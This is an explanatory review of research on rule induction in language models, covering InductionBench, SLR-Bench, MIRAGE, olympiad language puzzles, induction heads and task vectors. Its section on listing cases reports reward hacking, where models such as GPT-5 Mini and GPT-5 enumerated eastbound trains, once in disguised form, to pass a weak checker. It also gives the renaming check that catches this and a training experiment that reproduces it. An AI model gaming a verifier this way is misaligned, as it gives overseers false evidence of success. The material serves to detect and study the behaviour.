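compatibility = 1 if P reproduces every pair in the prompt, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a function has three rules and a model lists four, two of which are correct. Its recall is 67% and its precision is 50%. Its compatibility will usually be 0, because a missing rule normally leaves at least one pair wrong.

Compatibility has no partial credit. In the example with 15 pairs, a model that said the function returns every input unchanged would reproduce 14 of them and still score 0.

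### What the six models achieved

One of the harder settings had k = 4, four letters and three rules, with twice as many pairs as the characteristic sample. o3-mini's rules were compatible with the data for 10% of the ISL functions, 10% of the left OSL functions and 30% of the right OSL functions. The other five models scored 0% on all three types of function. Each table cell gives recall, precision and compatibility as percentages.

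| Model | ISL | Left OSL | Right OSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 / 5 / 0 | 10 / 6 / 0 | 10 / 11 / 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 / 4 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 | 13 / 2 / 0 |
| GPT-4o | 10 / 3 / 0 | 13 / 4 / 0 | 17 / 7 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 / 2 / 0 | 23 / 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| o1-mini | 37 / 22 / 0 | 43 / 32 / 0 | 27 / 18 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 73 / 60 / 10 | 67 / 69 / 10 | 63 / 62 / 30 |

Although o3-mini rarely got a whole function right, it found about two thirds of the individual rules. A model that finds each rule with probability 0.68, independently of the others, will find all three only 31% of the time, and to get the whole function right it must also avoid adding any wrong ones. Most of the other models found few correct rules and listed many incorrect ones.

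The window size, k, had the largest effect. For each value of k, the table below averages compatibility over 270 functions, which span all three function classes, two to four letters and one to three rules.

| Window size | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 34% | 95% |
| k = 3 | 12% | 78% |
| k = 4 | 6% | 42% |

The number of possible answers grows even faster than these scores fall. By Hua and colleagues' formula, with four letters and three rules, the number of ways to choose the letter sequences that the rules act on rises from 560 at k = 2 to 41,664 at k = 3 and about 2.8 million at k = 4. Adding rules also reduced compatibility, especially with larger windows, while adding letters had a smaller and less consistent effect.

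Hua and colleagues then gave o1-mini and o3-mini harder tasks, with five letters, four or five rules, and k = 4 or 5. Compatibility was 0% in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and setting, and 10% in the other two.

Adding similar solved problems to the prompt helped only with easier tasks. With k = 2, two letters and three rules, three solved problems raised Llama 3.3 70B's compatibility on ISL functions from 20% to 70%. With k = 4, compatibility stayed at 0%.

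### One set of answers, two overall scores

The benchmark's standard leaderboard has 1,080 tasks, with five to eight letters, three to five rules and k from 2 to 4. Hua and colleagues weight each setting by sᵏ, where s is the number of letters, so an eight-letter task with k = 4 counts about 164 times as much as a five-letter task with k = 2. Under this weighting, they report an average compatibility of 5.69% for o3-mini.

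Tasks with k = 4 make up a third of the leaderboard but carry 86% of the weight. No model produced a compatible answer to any of them, so even a model that solved every other task would have scored 14%.

Hua and colleagues also calculated scores using the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of the largest tasks. This raised o3-mini's compatibility to 33.93% and its recall from 28.93% to 57.58%. Both compatibility figures are weighted scores, not the share of tasks that o3-mini solved, and they differ only because of the weighting.

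### Which rules the models got wrong

Hua and colleagues classified the errors of Llama 3.3 70B, o1-mini and o3-mini. When a correct rule was missing from a model's list, the model had most often missed the pattern completely. The next most common error was writing a rule that was too general. For example, if the correct rule is "c becomes b after ab", a model might write "c becomes b after b", which changes too many strings.

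Most of the incorrect rules that models added had no clear relation to a correct one, though many were again too general. Few incorrect rules had the right context and letter but the wrong replacement. The main difficulty was therefore working out when a change happens.

Some of the models' rules were too specific. If the alphabet is a, b and c and the correct rule is "c becomes b after ab", a model might instead give three rules, for c after aab, bab and cab. Hua and colleagues describe this as finding individual cases without unifying them. The three rules are also incorrect, because they don't cover the string abc, where no letter comes before the a.

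### How much the low scores show

The individual compatibility scores are imprecise because each comes from only ten functions. A score of 10% means one success, and a model that could solve a quarter of such functions would score 0% about 6% of the time. The differences between o3-mini's 10% and 30% scores therefore mean little. Some table entries are also wrong. One compatibility score for o1-mini is 75%, which is impossible when each of ten functions counts as a success or a failure. The averages over 270 functions are much more reliable, and they clearly show that performance falls as the window grows.

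The hardest tasks also involve far more than a few observations. With k = 4 and four letters, twice the characteristic sample of an ISL function is about 680 pairs. *MIR-Bench*, which was designed to test induction from hundreds or thousands of examples, reports that inductive reasoning benchmarks typically show around ten. The closest InductionBench setting has k = 2 and two letters, with about 12 pairs in the prompt, and o3-mini's average compatibility in that setting was 96%.

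The word "simplest" in the title *InductionBench: LLMs Fail in the Simplest Complexity Class* describes the kind of rule, not the amount of work needed to find it. ISL and OSL functions are among the simplest in a mathematical hierarchy of string functions, but finding one may require comparing hundreds of nearly identical strings and keeping track of several rules at once. A model that could run code might avoid much of this work by implementing the known algorithm.

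A model could succeed by using that algorithm, so Hua and colleagues proposed two variants. In the first, the model isn't told the function class or k, so the characteristic sample alone may no longer determine the rule, as the baa example shows. The second uses functions that depend on both the input and the output, for which no known algorithm can reliably recover the rule from a finite set of examples. Success is then harder to attribute to a known method, but the examples are also no longer guaranteed to be sufficient.

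### Does more data confuse the models?

Compatibility fell steeply as Hua and colleagues added new pairs, although more examples should not make a rule harder to identify. It was close to zero when the prompt contained four or five times as many pairs as the characteristic sample. Repeating the original pairs, which lengthened the prompt without adding information, caused a much smaller drop. Hua and colleagues concluded that new data confused the models and that the models' reasoning was "not robustly inductive".

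Part of the decline could come from the scoring, since each new pair is another chance to fail. But a list of rules that stays within the stated class and window and reproduces the whole characteristic sample must describe the correct function, so it will reproduce any new pair too. The extra pairs can therefore catch only answers that break the stated limits, for example by including a rule with too much context, which the short strings never trigger. Unless many answers were like this, the models found the complete function less often when they had more data.

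The models may still have found as many individual rules as before, because missing one rule is enough to reduce compatibility to 0. Recall and precision could show whether they did, but Hua and colleagues report those measures only for prompts with twice the characteristic sample. There is therefore no evidence on whether recall and precision also fall as the number of pairs increases.

The new pairs may also be harder to interpret. For ISL functions, the characteristic sample already includes every string of up to k letters, so any new string must be longer. Several rules may change a longer string at once, making it harder to tell what each one did. Repeating the original pairs doesn't add this difficulty. So prompt length alone does not explain the decline, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of new examples from the effect of their complexity.

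InductionBench appears to have no published results for any model newer than o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, so it provides no direct evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

### Logic rules in SLR-Bench

Some newer models have been tested on SLR-Bench, a benchmark of logic rules introduced in *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025). In each task, some trains travel east and others west. The model sees a description of every train's cars, including their colour, length and wall type, and must write a rule that identifies the eastbound trains. It writes the rule in Prolog, a logic programming language, so that a program can check it.

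A task at the lowest level has one train in each direction. Each train has a single car, and the cars are alike except that the eastbound train's car is long and the westbound train's is short. The hidden rule is that a train is eastbound if it has a long car:

`eastbound(Train) :- has_car(Train, Car), car_len(Car, long).`

There are 20 levels in four tiers. Higher levels have more trains, more cars per train, more types of detail and longer rules. From level 6 onwards, a language model writes 30% of the hidden rules, which adds variety such as arithmetic and recursion. Its instructions include example rules such as "there are more green cars than yellow cars".

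The undated *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* gives accuracy on 250 tasks per tier. It counts a rule as correct only if the rule still works after the trains are renamed, which excludes answers that just list the eastbound trains. Conditions are the separate requirements in the hidden rule, such as a car being red or long.

| Tier | Trains shown | Conditions in hidden rule | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | GPT-5 |
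|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2–6 | 1–2 | 95% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Easy | 6–12 | 1–3 | 31% | 96% | 85% | 98% | 100% |
| Medium | 14–22 | 2–5 | 2% | 43% | 52% | 71% | 77% |
| Hard | 24–32 | 4–5 | 1% | 10% | 28% | 54% | 50% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash have the highest average scores. Their scores on hard tasks are too close to show which is better, since each has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Several newer models with downloadable weights do much worse on hard tasks, including GLM-4.7 (23%), Gemma 4 31B (12%) and Kimi K2.5 (8%).

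In Helff and colleagues' results table, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, scored 45% and 46% on the hard tier, although the results section is titled "LLMs Can't Do Induction at Scale" and says that no reasoning model succeeded on that tier. GPT-5 scored 90% on the easy tier and 72% on the medium tier, which were also lower than its scores on the leaderboard.

A model can score low because it writes invalid code as well as because it fails to find a rule. Only 80% of GLM-4.7's answers and 76% of Qwen 3.5 27B's were valid Prolog, so the checker couldn't test the rest. Invalid code doesn't explain the errors of GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash, whose answers were all valid Prolog. Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model is set to do. GPT-5 Mini solved 8% of hard tasks at its low setting and 44% at its high setting.

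### Finding a rule that fits is not always finding the hidden rule

The examples in an SLR-Bench task can fit more than one rule. In the level 1 task, "the train has a long car" and "every car in the train is long" both separate the two trains, but they give different answers for a train with one long car and one short car. Models are told to give the shortest correct rule, but the checker accepts any genuine rule that classifies all the trains shown correctly. It does not test the rule on held-out trains.

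SLR-Bench accuracy is closer to InductionBench's compatibility than to its recall. But a compatible answer in InductionBench must be the correct function if it stays within the stated limits, whereas a successful answer in SLR-Bench may still differ from the hidden rule on new cases.

A rule is much less likely to fit the examples by luck when there are more of them. An unrelated rule with an even chance of classifying each train correctly would fit two trains one time in four, but 32 trains only about once in four billion. Success on the hard tier is therefore better evidence that the model found a real pattern than success on the basic tier, though it does not prove that the model found the hidden rule.

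*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou) uses a related test. The model sees several small worlds in which some objects have a target property, and it must write one logical formula that picks out exactly those objects in every world. Each world is finite, so a solver can check the formula completely. A formula that works in all the worlds shown may still fail in a new one.

SLR-Bench scores also suggest that older results can become outdated quickly. o3-mini, the best model in the InductionBench study, solved 10% of the hard train tasks in SLR-Bench, while GPT-5, released later the same year, solved 50%. Later models might also do better on InductionBench, but its tasks are too different to predict by how much. The SLR-Bench leaderboard has no results for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or any Claude model, so it does not show what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

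## Do models memorise and match examples instead of finding the rule?

Some models do, but "memorising" can mean three things, and the evidence for each comes from different models. A model may recall a puzzle or its answer from its training data. It may list the examples it was shown instead of giving a rule. Or it may answer a new case by analogy with the most similar examples, which is called neighbour-based inference.

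Memorisation, listing examples and neighbour-based inference each need a different test. Suppose the rule is "swap the first and last items" and the examples include [5, 9] → [9, 5]. A model trained on this puzzle could answer without using the examples, so a tester can remove them, or change how the puzzle looks while keeping its rule. A model that lists examples might write "[5, 9] gives [9, 5]" and so on for every pair shown, which fits all the observations but fails when the tester changes the items. Neighbour-based inference is harder to detect because it often gives the right answer. The tester has to vary how closely the examples resemble the new case, since a model that applies the rule should do about as well with distant examples as with close ones.

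### Right answers without the right rule

The best-known evidence for neighbour-based inference comes from *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that scores stated rules and answers to new cases separately. A program builds each rule from an operation on a list of digits. The operation may add items together, copy one item over another, apply a formula such as 3x + 2, fill positions with a constant, or swap items. For example, the rule [A, B, C] → [B + C, B + C, C] turns [3, 4, 7] into [11, 11, 7].

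The same rules appear in four forms: plain lists, word problems (such as trades in which each position in the list stands for a type of goods), Python functions, and strings of letters. The model sees five examples and, depending on the task, either states the rule or works out the output for a new input. The table gives accuracy on lists of three numbers and on the matching word problems.

| Model | Lists: rule | Lists: new case | Word problems: rule | Word problems: new case |
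|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47% | 68% | 29% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 68% | 32% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 | 44% | 79% | 35% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 30% | 11% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 26% | 0% | 11% |

Models did better on new cases than on stating rules in almost every condition. But the gap was often small in word problems, and it occasionally reversed. With lists of eight numbers, GPT-4 stated 46% of the rules correctly but got 42% of the new cases right.

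To test whether new cases are simply easier to guess, Li and colleagues gave models three examples and altered one so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50% to 13% on rules and from 66% to 15% on new cases, and Claude 3.5 showed similar drops, so both tasks depended heavily on the examples. The result also counts against the crudest kind of matching, in which a model uses only the most similar example. Such a model should lose about a third of its correct answers when one of the three examples is altered at random, but on new cases Claude 3.5 lost two thirds and GPT-4o more than three quarters.

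Two other experiments suggested that the models were not relying on a general rule. When Li and colleagues added examples one at a time, models usually got a new case right before they could state the rule. Models also did worse when the examples and the new case were in different forms, such as lists followed by a word problem, even though the rule was the same.

A model might still use a rule that it cannot state. But ambiguous examples cannot explain the whole gap, because Liu and colleagues also found a gap when the examples determined the rule. Each item had seven or eight attributes, of which at most three or four mattered, but the rules that models stated included between 6.6 and 7.5 on average. None of the four models ever picked out exactly the right attributes. This is consistent with models comparing whole items instead of isolating the attributes that matter, though Liu and colleagues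 did not test that explanation.

### Near and distant examples

To measure how close an example is to a new case, Li and colleagues used the largest difference between numbers in the same position, known as the Chebyshev distance. For an example with input x and a new input t,

d(x, t) = maxᵢ |xᵢ − tᵢ|.

The distance between [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7] is 1. The distance between [3, 3, 7] and [3, 9, 7] is 6, even though two of the three numbers match.

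They then built prompts from one kind of example at a time. In near examples, every number was within 1 of the corresponding number in the new case. In mixed examples, some numbers were that close but not all, and in distant examples none were. GPT-4o had these accuracies with five examples of five numbers each:

| Form | Random examples | Near | Mixed | Distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 66% | 84% | 69% | 49% |
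| Word problems | 36% | 52% | 35% | 23% |
| Python functions | 71% | 84% | 72% | 57% |
| Strings | 46% | 63% | 50% | 36% |

When GPT-4o saw three or eight examples, it did best with examples similar to the test input and worst with distant ones. It gained 13 to 18 percentage points from similar examples compared with random ones. This is good evidence that similarity helps, because examples near the test input also resemble one another and so reveal less about how the rule treats other inputs. A solver looking for the general rule should gain little from them.

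But GPT-4o also solved about half of the list problems using only distant examples. Near examples rarely occur by chance. Two random digits are within 1 of each other 28% of the time, so all five positions match that closely in only about 0.2% (0.28⁵) of random examples. Fewer than one random prompt in a hundred would contain a near example, so near examples cannot explain most of GPT-4o's 66%. Mixed examples, which would make up about 80% of random ones, may have helped.

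Inferring an answer from a similar example still requires a rule, though one of limited range. Li and colleagues illustrate neighbour-based inference with [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7] as a guide to [3, 4, 7]. Copying that output would be wrong, because the correct answer is [11, 11, 7]. To get it, the model has to apply the rule that raising the second number by one raises each of the first two outputs by one.

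To measure how far GPT-4o generalises, Li and colleagues took cases it had answered correctly and tested it on others nearby, using the same examples. With near examples, its accuracy was above 90% within a distance of 1 in one setting. Accuracy fell as the distance grew, to around 50% over the full range of digits in another setting. The model generalised further when the examples were more spread out. "Local generalisation" therefore describes the behaviour better than "copying".

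These results apply to models from 2023 and 2024 that were not trained to reason at length. Li and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, because access was limited. They also compared only the models' outputs, so their experiments do not show whether the models used the internal circuits known to copy patterns from a prompt. MIRAGE appears to have no published results for reasoning models.

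### Copying in newer models

The closest test of newer models is *HERO'S JOURNEY*, the 2026 set of text games. In a typical game, the player must choose the weapon that defeats a guardian. The right weapon depends on the guardian's class and role, and the player must infer the rule from accounts of earlier fights. Players score higher if they succeed in fewer attempts.

The researchers varied how many accounts they gave the model, from none to twice as many as it needed to determine the rule. A model that uses the rule should improve until the accounts are sufficient and then level off. They tested two OpenAI reasoning models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-OSS 120B, and the results clearly followed this pattern in four of the eight types of game. In one of the four, the guardian's class determined the weapon's size and the guardian's role determined its colour. The required combination never appeared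 in the accounts, so copying a weapon from them could not have worked.

In another game, the class decided whether the role affected the weapon's size or its colour. The models scored highest when they had too few accounts to work out the rule, and their scores fell as they were given more. The scores followed the success rate of a player who picks at random from the weapons already seen, which is 25% if the right weapon is among four. Such a player does better with fewer accounts because there are fewer weapons to choose from. The same models therefore seem to have used the rule in some games and copied weapons from the accounts in others.

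*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that, on tasks combining images and text, models that stated more accurate rules also gave more accurate answers. This is some evidence that the answers came from the rules rather than from matching examples, but it is weak because a stronger model may be better at both stating rules and answering.

### Listing the cases to pass the test

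A list of cases can pass a test that checks only whether an answer fits the examples. In SLR-Bench, the benchmark of eastbound and westbound trains, a model should write a rule such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". As Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, report, GPT-5 Mini answered one task by naming the eastbound trains:

`eastbound(train0). eastbound(train1). ... eastbound(train9).`

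GPT-5 gave a disguised version in another task:

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0_1); ...; has_car(T,car10_1).`

This apparent rule about cars still picks out the trains one by one, because the semicolons mean "or" and the names identify individual cars. Prolog treats anything it cannot prove as false, so either answer would classify every new train as westbound.

To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues run each one on the original task, then on a copy in which every train and car has a new name but the same colour, length and other features. A rule about red cars works on both, but a list that mentions `train0` fails on the copy because no train there has that name. The check needs only the model's final answer, so it works on models whose internals are secret. However, a model could pass by describing each eastbound train in enough detail to single it out, since renaming doesn't change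 those details.

*Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* counts answers that passed the original check but failed after renaming. "Reward hacking" usually means earning a reward without doing the intended task.

| Model and reasoning setting | Listing answers in 1,000 tasks | Listing answers in the 250 hard tasks | Hard tasks solved with a genuine rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano (medium) | 368 | 184 | 3% |
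| o3-mini | 140 | 102 | 10% |
| GPT-5 Mini (high) | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 120B (medium) | 57 | 36 | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 | 0 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 0 | 0 | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

The behaviour is concentrated in a few models. The leaderboard has 56 entries, counting each reasoning setting separately, and 30 of them have no listing answers. Only seven have more than 20, all for OpenAI models.

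Listing is also much more common on difficult tasks. Helff and colleagues found 40 cases in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones, which suggests that models fall back on it when they cannot find a rule. They also argue that more reasoning leads to more listing, because GPT-5 Mini's count rose from 0 at its low reasoning setting to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Other models on the leaderboard don't follow that trend. Across the same settings, GPT-OSS 120B's count went from 4 to 57 to 11, and GPT-5 Nano's went from 70 to 368 to 325.

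Helff and colleagues trace the behaviour to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. In their comparison, every answer that listed cases came from a model they knew or presumed had this training. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral 3 models, which they classed as lacking it, produced none. But the training does not always have this effect. OLMo 3 32B had it and never listed cases, while OLMo 3.1 32B, which had more of it, did so 13 times.

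They also isolated the cause by training two identical copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on SLR-Bench tasks for about 500 steps, rewarding one for fitting the original trains and the other for fitting the renamed ones. The second copy's scores under the two checks stayed together throughout training. The first copy's scores stayed together until about step 250, after which its score on the original names kept rising while its score on the renamed trains levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10.

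The experiment shows that training with a weak checker can lead a model to list cases, at least for one small model with one run per checker. It doesn't show that the larger models learned to do this in the same way, since their developers haven't published the training tasks. A model that lists cases may still be able to find rules. GPT-5 Mini, at its high setting, wrote genuine rules for 44% of the hard tasks and listed cases for another 24%.

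### Puzzles in a disguised language

Linguistics olympiads are competitions in which school students work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. Ramji and Ramji (2024), in *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, reproduce a puzzle in Rapa Nui, the language of Easter Island. Its examples include:

- "We see you" → *tike'a tātou koe*
- "I see you" → *tike'a au koe*
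- "We bite the bone" → *ŋau tātou ivi*
- "We hit the bird" → *pu'a tātou manu*

The task is to translate "The bird bites you". The verb comes first in every sentence, followed by the subject and then the object, so the answer is *ŋau manu koe*.

The puzzle comes from modeLing, a dataset of new problems written so that models could not have seen them in past competitions. When Ramji and Ramji removed the example translations, ten models from 2024 or earlier got between 0% and 1.5% right. With the examples, GPT-4o scored 59% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 62%. These models were not recalling the answers, but they may still have matched examples, because a solver can build many of the translations by replacing words in a similar sentence.

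Models are more likely to have memorised puzzles that have been published. LINGOLY, a 2024 benchmark by Bean and colleagues, took 1,133 questions from 90 UK Linguistics Olympiad puzzles. According to *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025), Bean and colleagues found that models beat people on several types of puzzle but still struggled with multi-step reasoning when they could not rely on memory.

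A successor, *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025), rewrote 82 of the olympiad's problems in up to six invented spellings each. Each new spelling had to preserve the rule behind the problem. In Turkish, for instance, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after e or i and *-suz* after o or u. An invented spelling can replace these letters, but it must keep e paired with i and o paired with u. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and found that the same reasoning still solved every problem in it.

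The best models scored about 59% on the original spellings, but GPT-5 had the top score on the disguised versions with only 48%. Its score fell to 29% when Khouja and colleagues counted only its worst result across the versions of each question. The drop was largest for some widely spoken languages, with scores on a Japanese problem and a Finnish problem falling by 59 percentage points each.

Much of this gap probably comes from knowing the language rather than remembering the puzzle. With the necessary examples removed, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, but only 2% of the disguised ones. For example, it could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh because it already knew Welsh. Khouja and colleagues also tested some models on five problems from 2025 before they appeared online. Disguising these problems lowered scores by a similar amount, although the models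 could not have seen them in training.

Odd spelling may also make a puzzle harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned 172 people to original or disguised versions of six fairly easy problems, and those given the disguised versions scored 5.7 points lower. On the same problems, models lost 8.6 points on average, but reasoning models lost 5.8, about as much as people, so the odd spelling alone could explain their whole drop. There is no such comparison with people for the harder problems, where the disguise had a larger effect on languages with more speakers.

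The results therefore support the claim that models up to GPT-5 used prior knowledge of real languages to score higher, but they don't show that the models depended on it entirely. GPT-5 still solved 81% of the easiest disguised problems, though only about 31% of the hardest.

### Familiar symbols with new meanings

Recall can also interfere with applying a new rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) changed the usual assumptions of familiar tasks, for instance by asking for arithmetic in an unusual number base. According to O'Brien and colleagues' summary, models performed much worse on the changed tasks than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues told the models the altered rule, so the study mainly tested whether models could apply it.

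Later models did better with unfamiliar rules of this kind. On *KOR-Bench*, which also states new rules in the prompt, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 72.9%, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 58.0%. Both models are from 2024.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models failed to find a hidden rule or failed to stop using ordinary arithmetic. In one version of the task, "+" might mean multiplication. In the control, a meaningless letter replaced the sign, as in "5 A 4", but the solver had to find the same kind of rule. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 96.4% with letters but only 28.8% with familiar signs. With 512 examples, it scored 99.6% with letters and still only 44.5% with signs.

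The model could infer what an unknown symbol meant, but it had difficulty with "+" because the examples did not fully overcome its strong prior about that symbol's meaning. Low scores on altered tasks can therefore understate how well a model infers rules when no familiar rule conflicts with the new one.

Another experiment shows that such models took some account of the examples. O'Brien and colleagues gave 64 examples to Qwen2.5 14B and looked at questions where ordinary arithmetic gives the wrong answer. The model fell back on ordinary arithmetic 14.5% of the time when the examples shared a rule and 44.5% of the time when every example followed a different one, so it was evidently sensitive to whether there was a shared rule.

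### When similarity is a reasonable guide

People also generalise by similarity, as players of Tenenbaum's number game did when no simple rule stood out. Answering from similar cases can therefore be a sensible response to weak evidence.

A few examples often fit many rules. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether answers they had marked wrong followed from some other rule that fitted all the examples. Counting those answers as correct raised GPT-5's accuracy by 59 percentage points when it saw one example, but by almost nothing when it saw 16. A model that misses the intended rule after one example may therefore have found another rule that fits, but this explanation is much weaker after 16.

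Similarity is an especially good guide in MIRAGE. Li and colleagues prove that all its rules are continuous, which here means that a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output, so nearby examples must have outputs close to the right answer. Similarity is less reliable when a rule has a sharp boundary, like the earlier list rule that changes after eight items. That rule treats lists of eight and nine items differently, even though they are very similar.

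Some models learn rules with sharp boundaries about as well as people do. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) tested models on logical rules for sorting objects and found that the best, including GPT-4, were about as accurate as the human participants. The paper notes that similar accuracy does not show that the models induced the same rules as people.

The human study in *HERO'S JOURNEY* suggests one difference between people and some models. Its seven participants generally did well when they had found the rule and poorly when they had not. Some models, most visibly Gemini 3.1 Flash, could state hardly any rules but still did better than people who had also missed them. Either copying from earlier fights or following a rule they could not explain would produce this pattern.

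## What happens inside a model when it continues a pattern?

Researchers examine the calculations inside models to tell whether they are copying or following an unstated rule. They have found some mechanisms that copy whatever followed an earlier match for the current text, and others that represent what the examples have in common.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and updates that vector in a series of layers. Attention heads within these layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each token, a head uses a standard learned in training to score how well each earlier token matches the current one, and it brings in information mainly from the best matches.

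### Copying what came next

An induction head continues a sequence of the form A B … A with B. For example, if a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the head continues it with "Potter". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how an induction head works together with a head in an earlier layer.

1. The earlier head copies information about each token into the token after it, so "Potter" now carries the mark "comes after Harry".
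2. The induction head compares the new "Harry" with all such marks and finds the best match at "Potter".
3. It copies "Potter" forward, which raises the probability that the model will write "Potter" next.

This works for any A and B, even random tokens, so it doesn't depend on the model having memorised a common phrase in training. But the head is still copying. It applies a rule fixed in training, "what followed this token before will follow it again", and does not infer a new one from the prompt. In the earlier number lists with swapped ends, the right number after "[6, 0, 2, 8] → [" is 8, but a simple induction head would match the earlier arrows and favour the numbers that came after them, which are 5, 9, 4 and 3.

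Copying can also produce a valid conclusion by accident. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, gave 13 models prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". Most of the models usually wrote "Sam made dinner", which follows. But when the second sentence was "Sam made dinner", they usually wrote "Ann had lunch", which does not follow. In both cases, a model can get its answer by copying the name that has appeared only once and the words that came after it.

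Some induction heads are "fuzzy": they match similar items as well as identical ones. Olsson and colleagues tested one in a model with 13 billion parameters, using lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3". The label was 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. At "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same label but shares no words with it, rather than to "grey bird". On similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to lines of the right category.

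Fuzzy matching lets a model label a combination it has never seen, so it is a plausible mechanism for neighbour-based inference. It can also come close to following a rule. If a head matches pairs only by whether they contain a month and an animal, it will give the same answers as the rule "a month and an animal make 0". However, a head that only copies can't produce an output that isn't in the prompt, so it could not get from [10, 10, 7] to [11, 11, 7] in the earlier MIRAGE example.

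### A vector that stands for the task

Copying also cannot explain how a model continues "hot → cold, up → down, dark →" with "light", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of such a task, which they call a function vector. They extracted it in three steps:

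1. They gave a model many prompts with examples of one task, such as finding antonyms, and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output at a time with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
3. They chose the heads with the largest effect across many tasks (10 of the 448 in GPT-J, a model from 2021) and added up those heads' average outputs for the task.

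They then added this vector to the model's calculations about a third of the way through its layers while it processed a new prompt. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
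| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the vector for English-to-French translation it wrote "tous les jours".

In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave a model examples followed by a dummy question and saved its entire internal state at the final arrow, in one of the middle layers. They then inserted this "task vector" at the same place in a prompt that contained only a new question. The vector could not contain the answer, because the model had not seen the new question when it produced the vector. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this method kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a vector, the models kept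 only 10–20%.

Hendel and colleagues also gave the model examples of one task and a vector from another. When the examples showed "give the next letter" but the vector came from "change to upper case", the model gave the correct upper-case letter 77% of the time, so it relied mainly on the vector.

These results suggest that models don't always answer by comparing a new case with individual examples, because a single vector can replace the examples and work for many inputs, as a rule does. The vector also contains more than a list of likely answers. The words most strongly associated with the country-to-capital vector include "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", but when Todd and colleagues rebuilt vectors from only the 100 most strongly associated words, most of the rebuilt vectors worked far less well. Accuracy on antonyms fell from 48% to 5%.

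But Todd and colleagues describe the vector as triggering a procedure that later layers carry out, so it does not contain the whole rule. The models had already learned antonyms and capital cities in training, so the vector may only indicate which known task to perform. Success on these tasks doesn't show that a model can build a compact representation of a new rule.

Combining vectors gave mixed results. To make a vector for "the capital of the last country in the list", Todd and colleagues took the vector for "the capital of the first country", added the one for "the last item" and subtracted the one for "the first item". GPT-J scored 60% with the result, compared with 32% when it saw ten examples of the task. When the task was to translate the last word into French, a vector made the same way scored 6%, compared with 45% with examples.

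### What one vector cannot hold

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single example blended from all the examples in the prompt. They tested this on tasks that run in both directions, such as "a → A, B → b", where the model must switch each letter's case. Llama 7B scored 100% with ten examples in the prompt but 55% with a task vector. When the task ran in only one direction, the task vector scored 91% for lower to upper case and 99% for the reverse. In the two-way task, the model could often produce the right letter but not choose the right case.

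This prediction is based on a simplified model in which one blended example gives a rank-one matrix, W = uvᵀ. This matrix turns any input x into (v · x)u, so every output is a multiple of the same vector u. A two-way task needs Wx = y and Wy = x. Both x and y must then be multiples of u, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice to x must return x, so c² = 1 and y is either x or −x.

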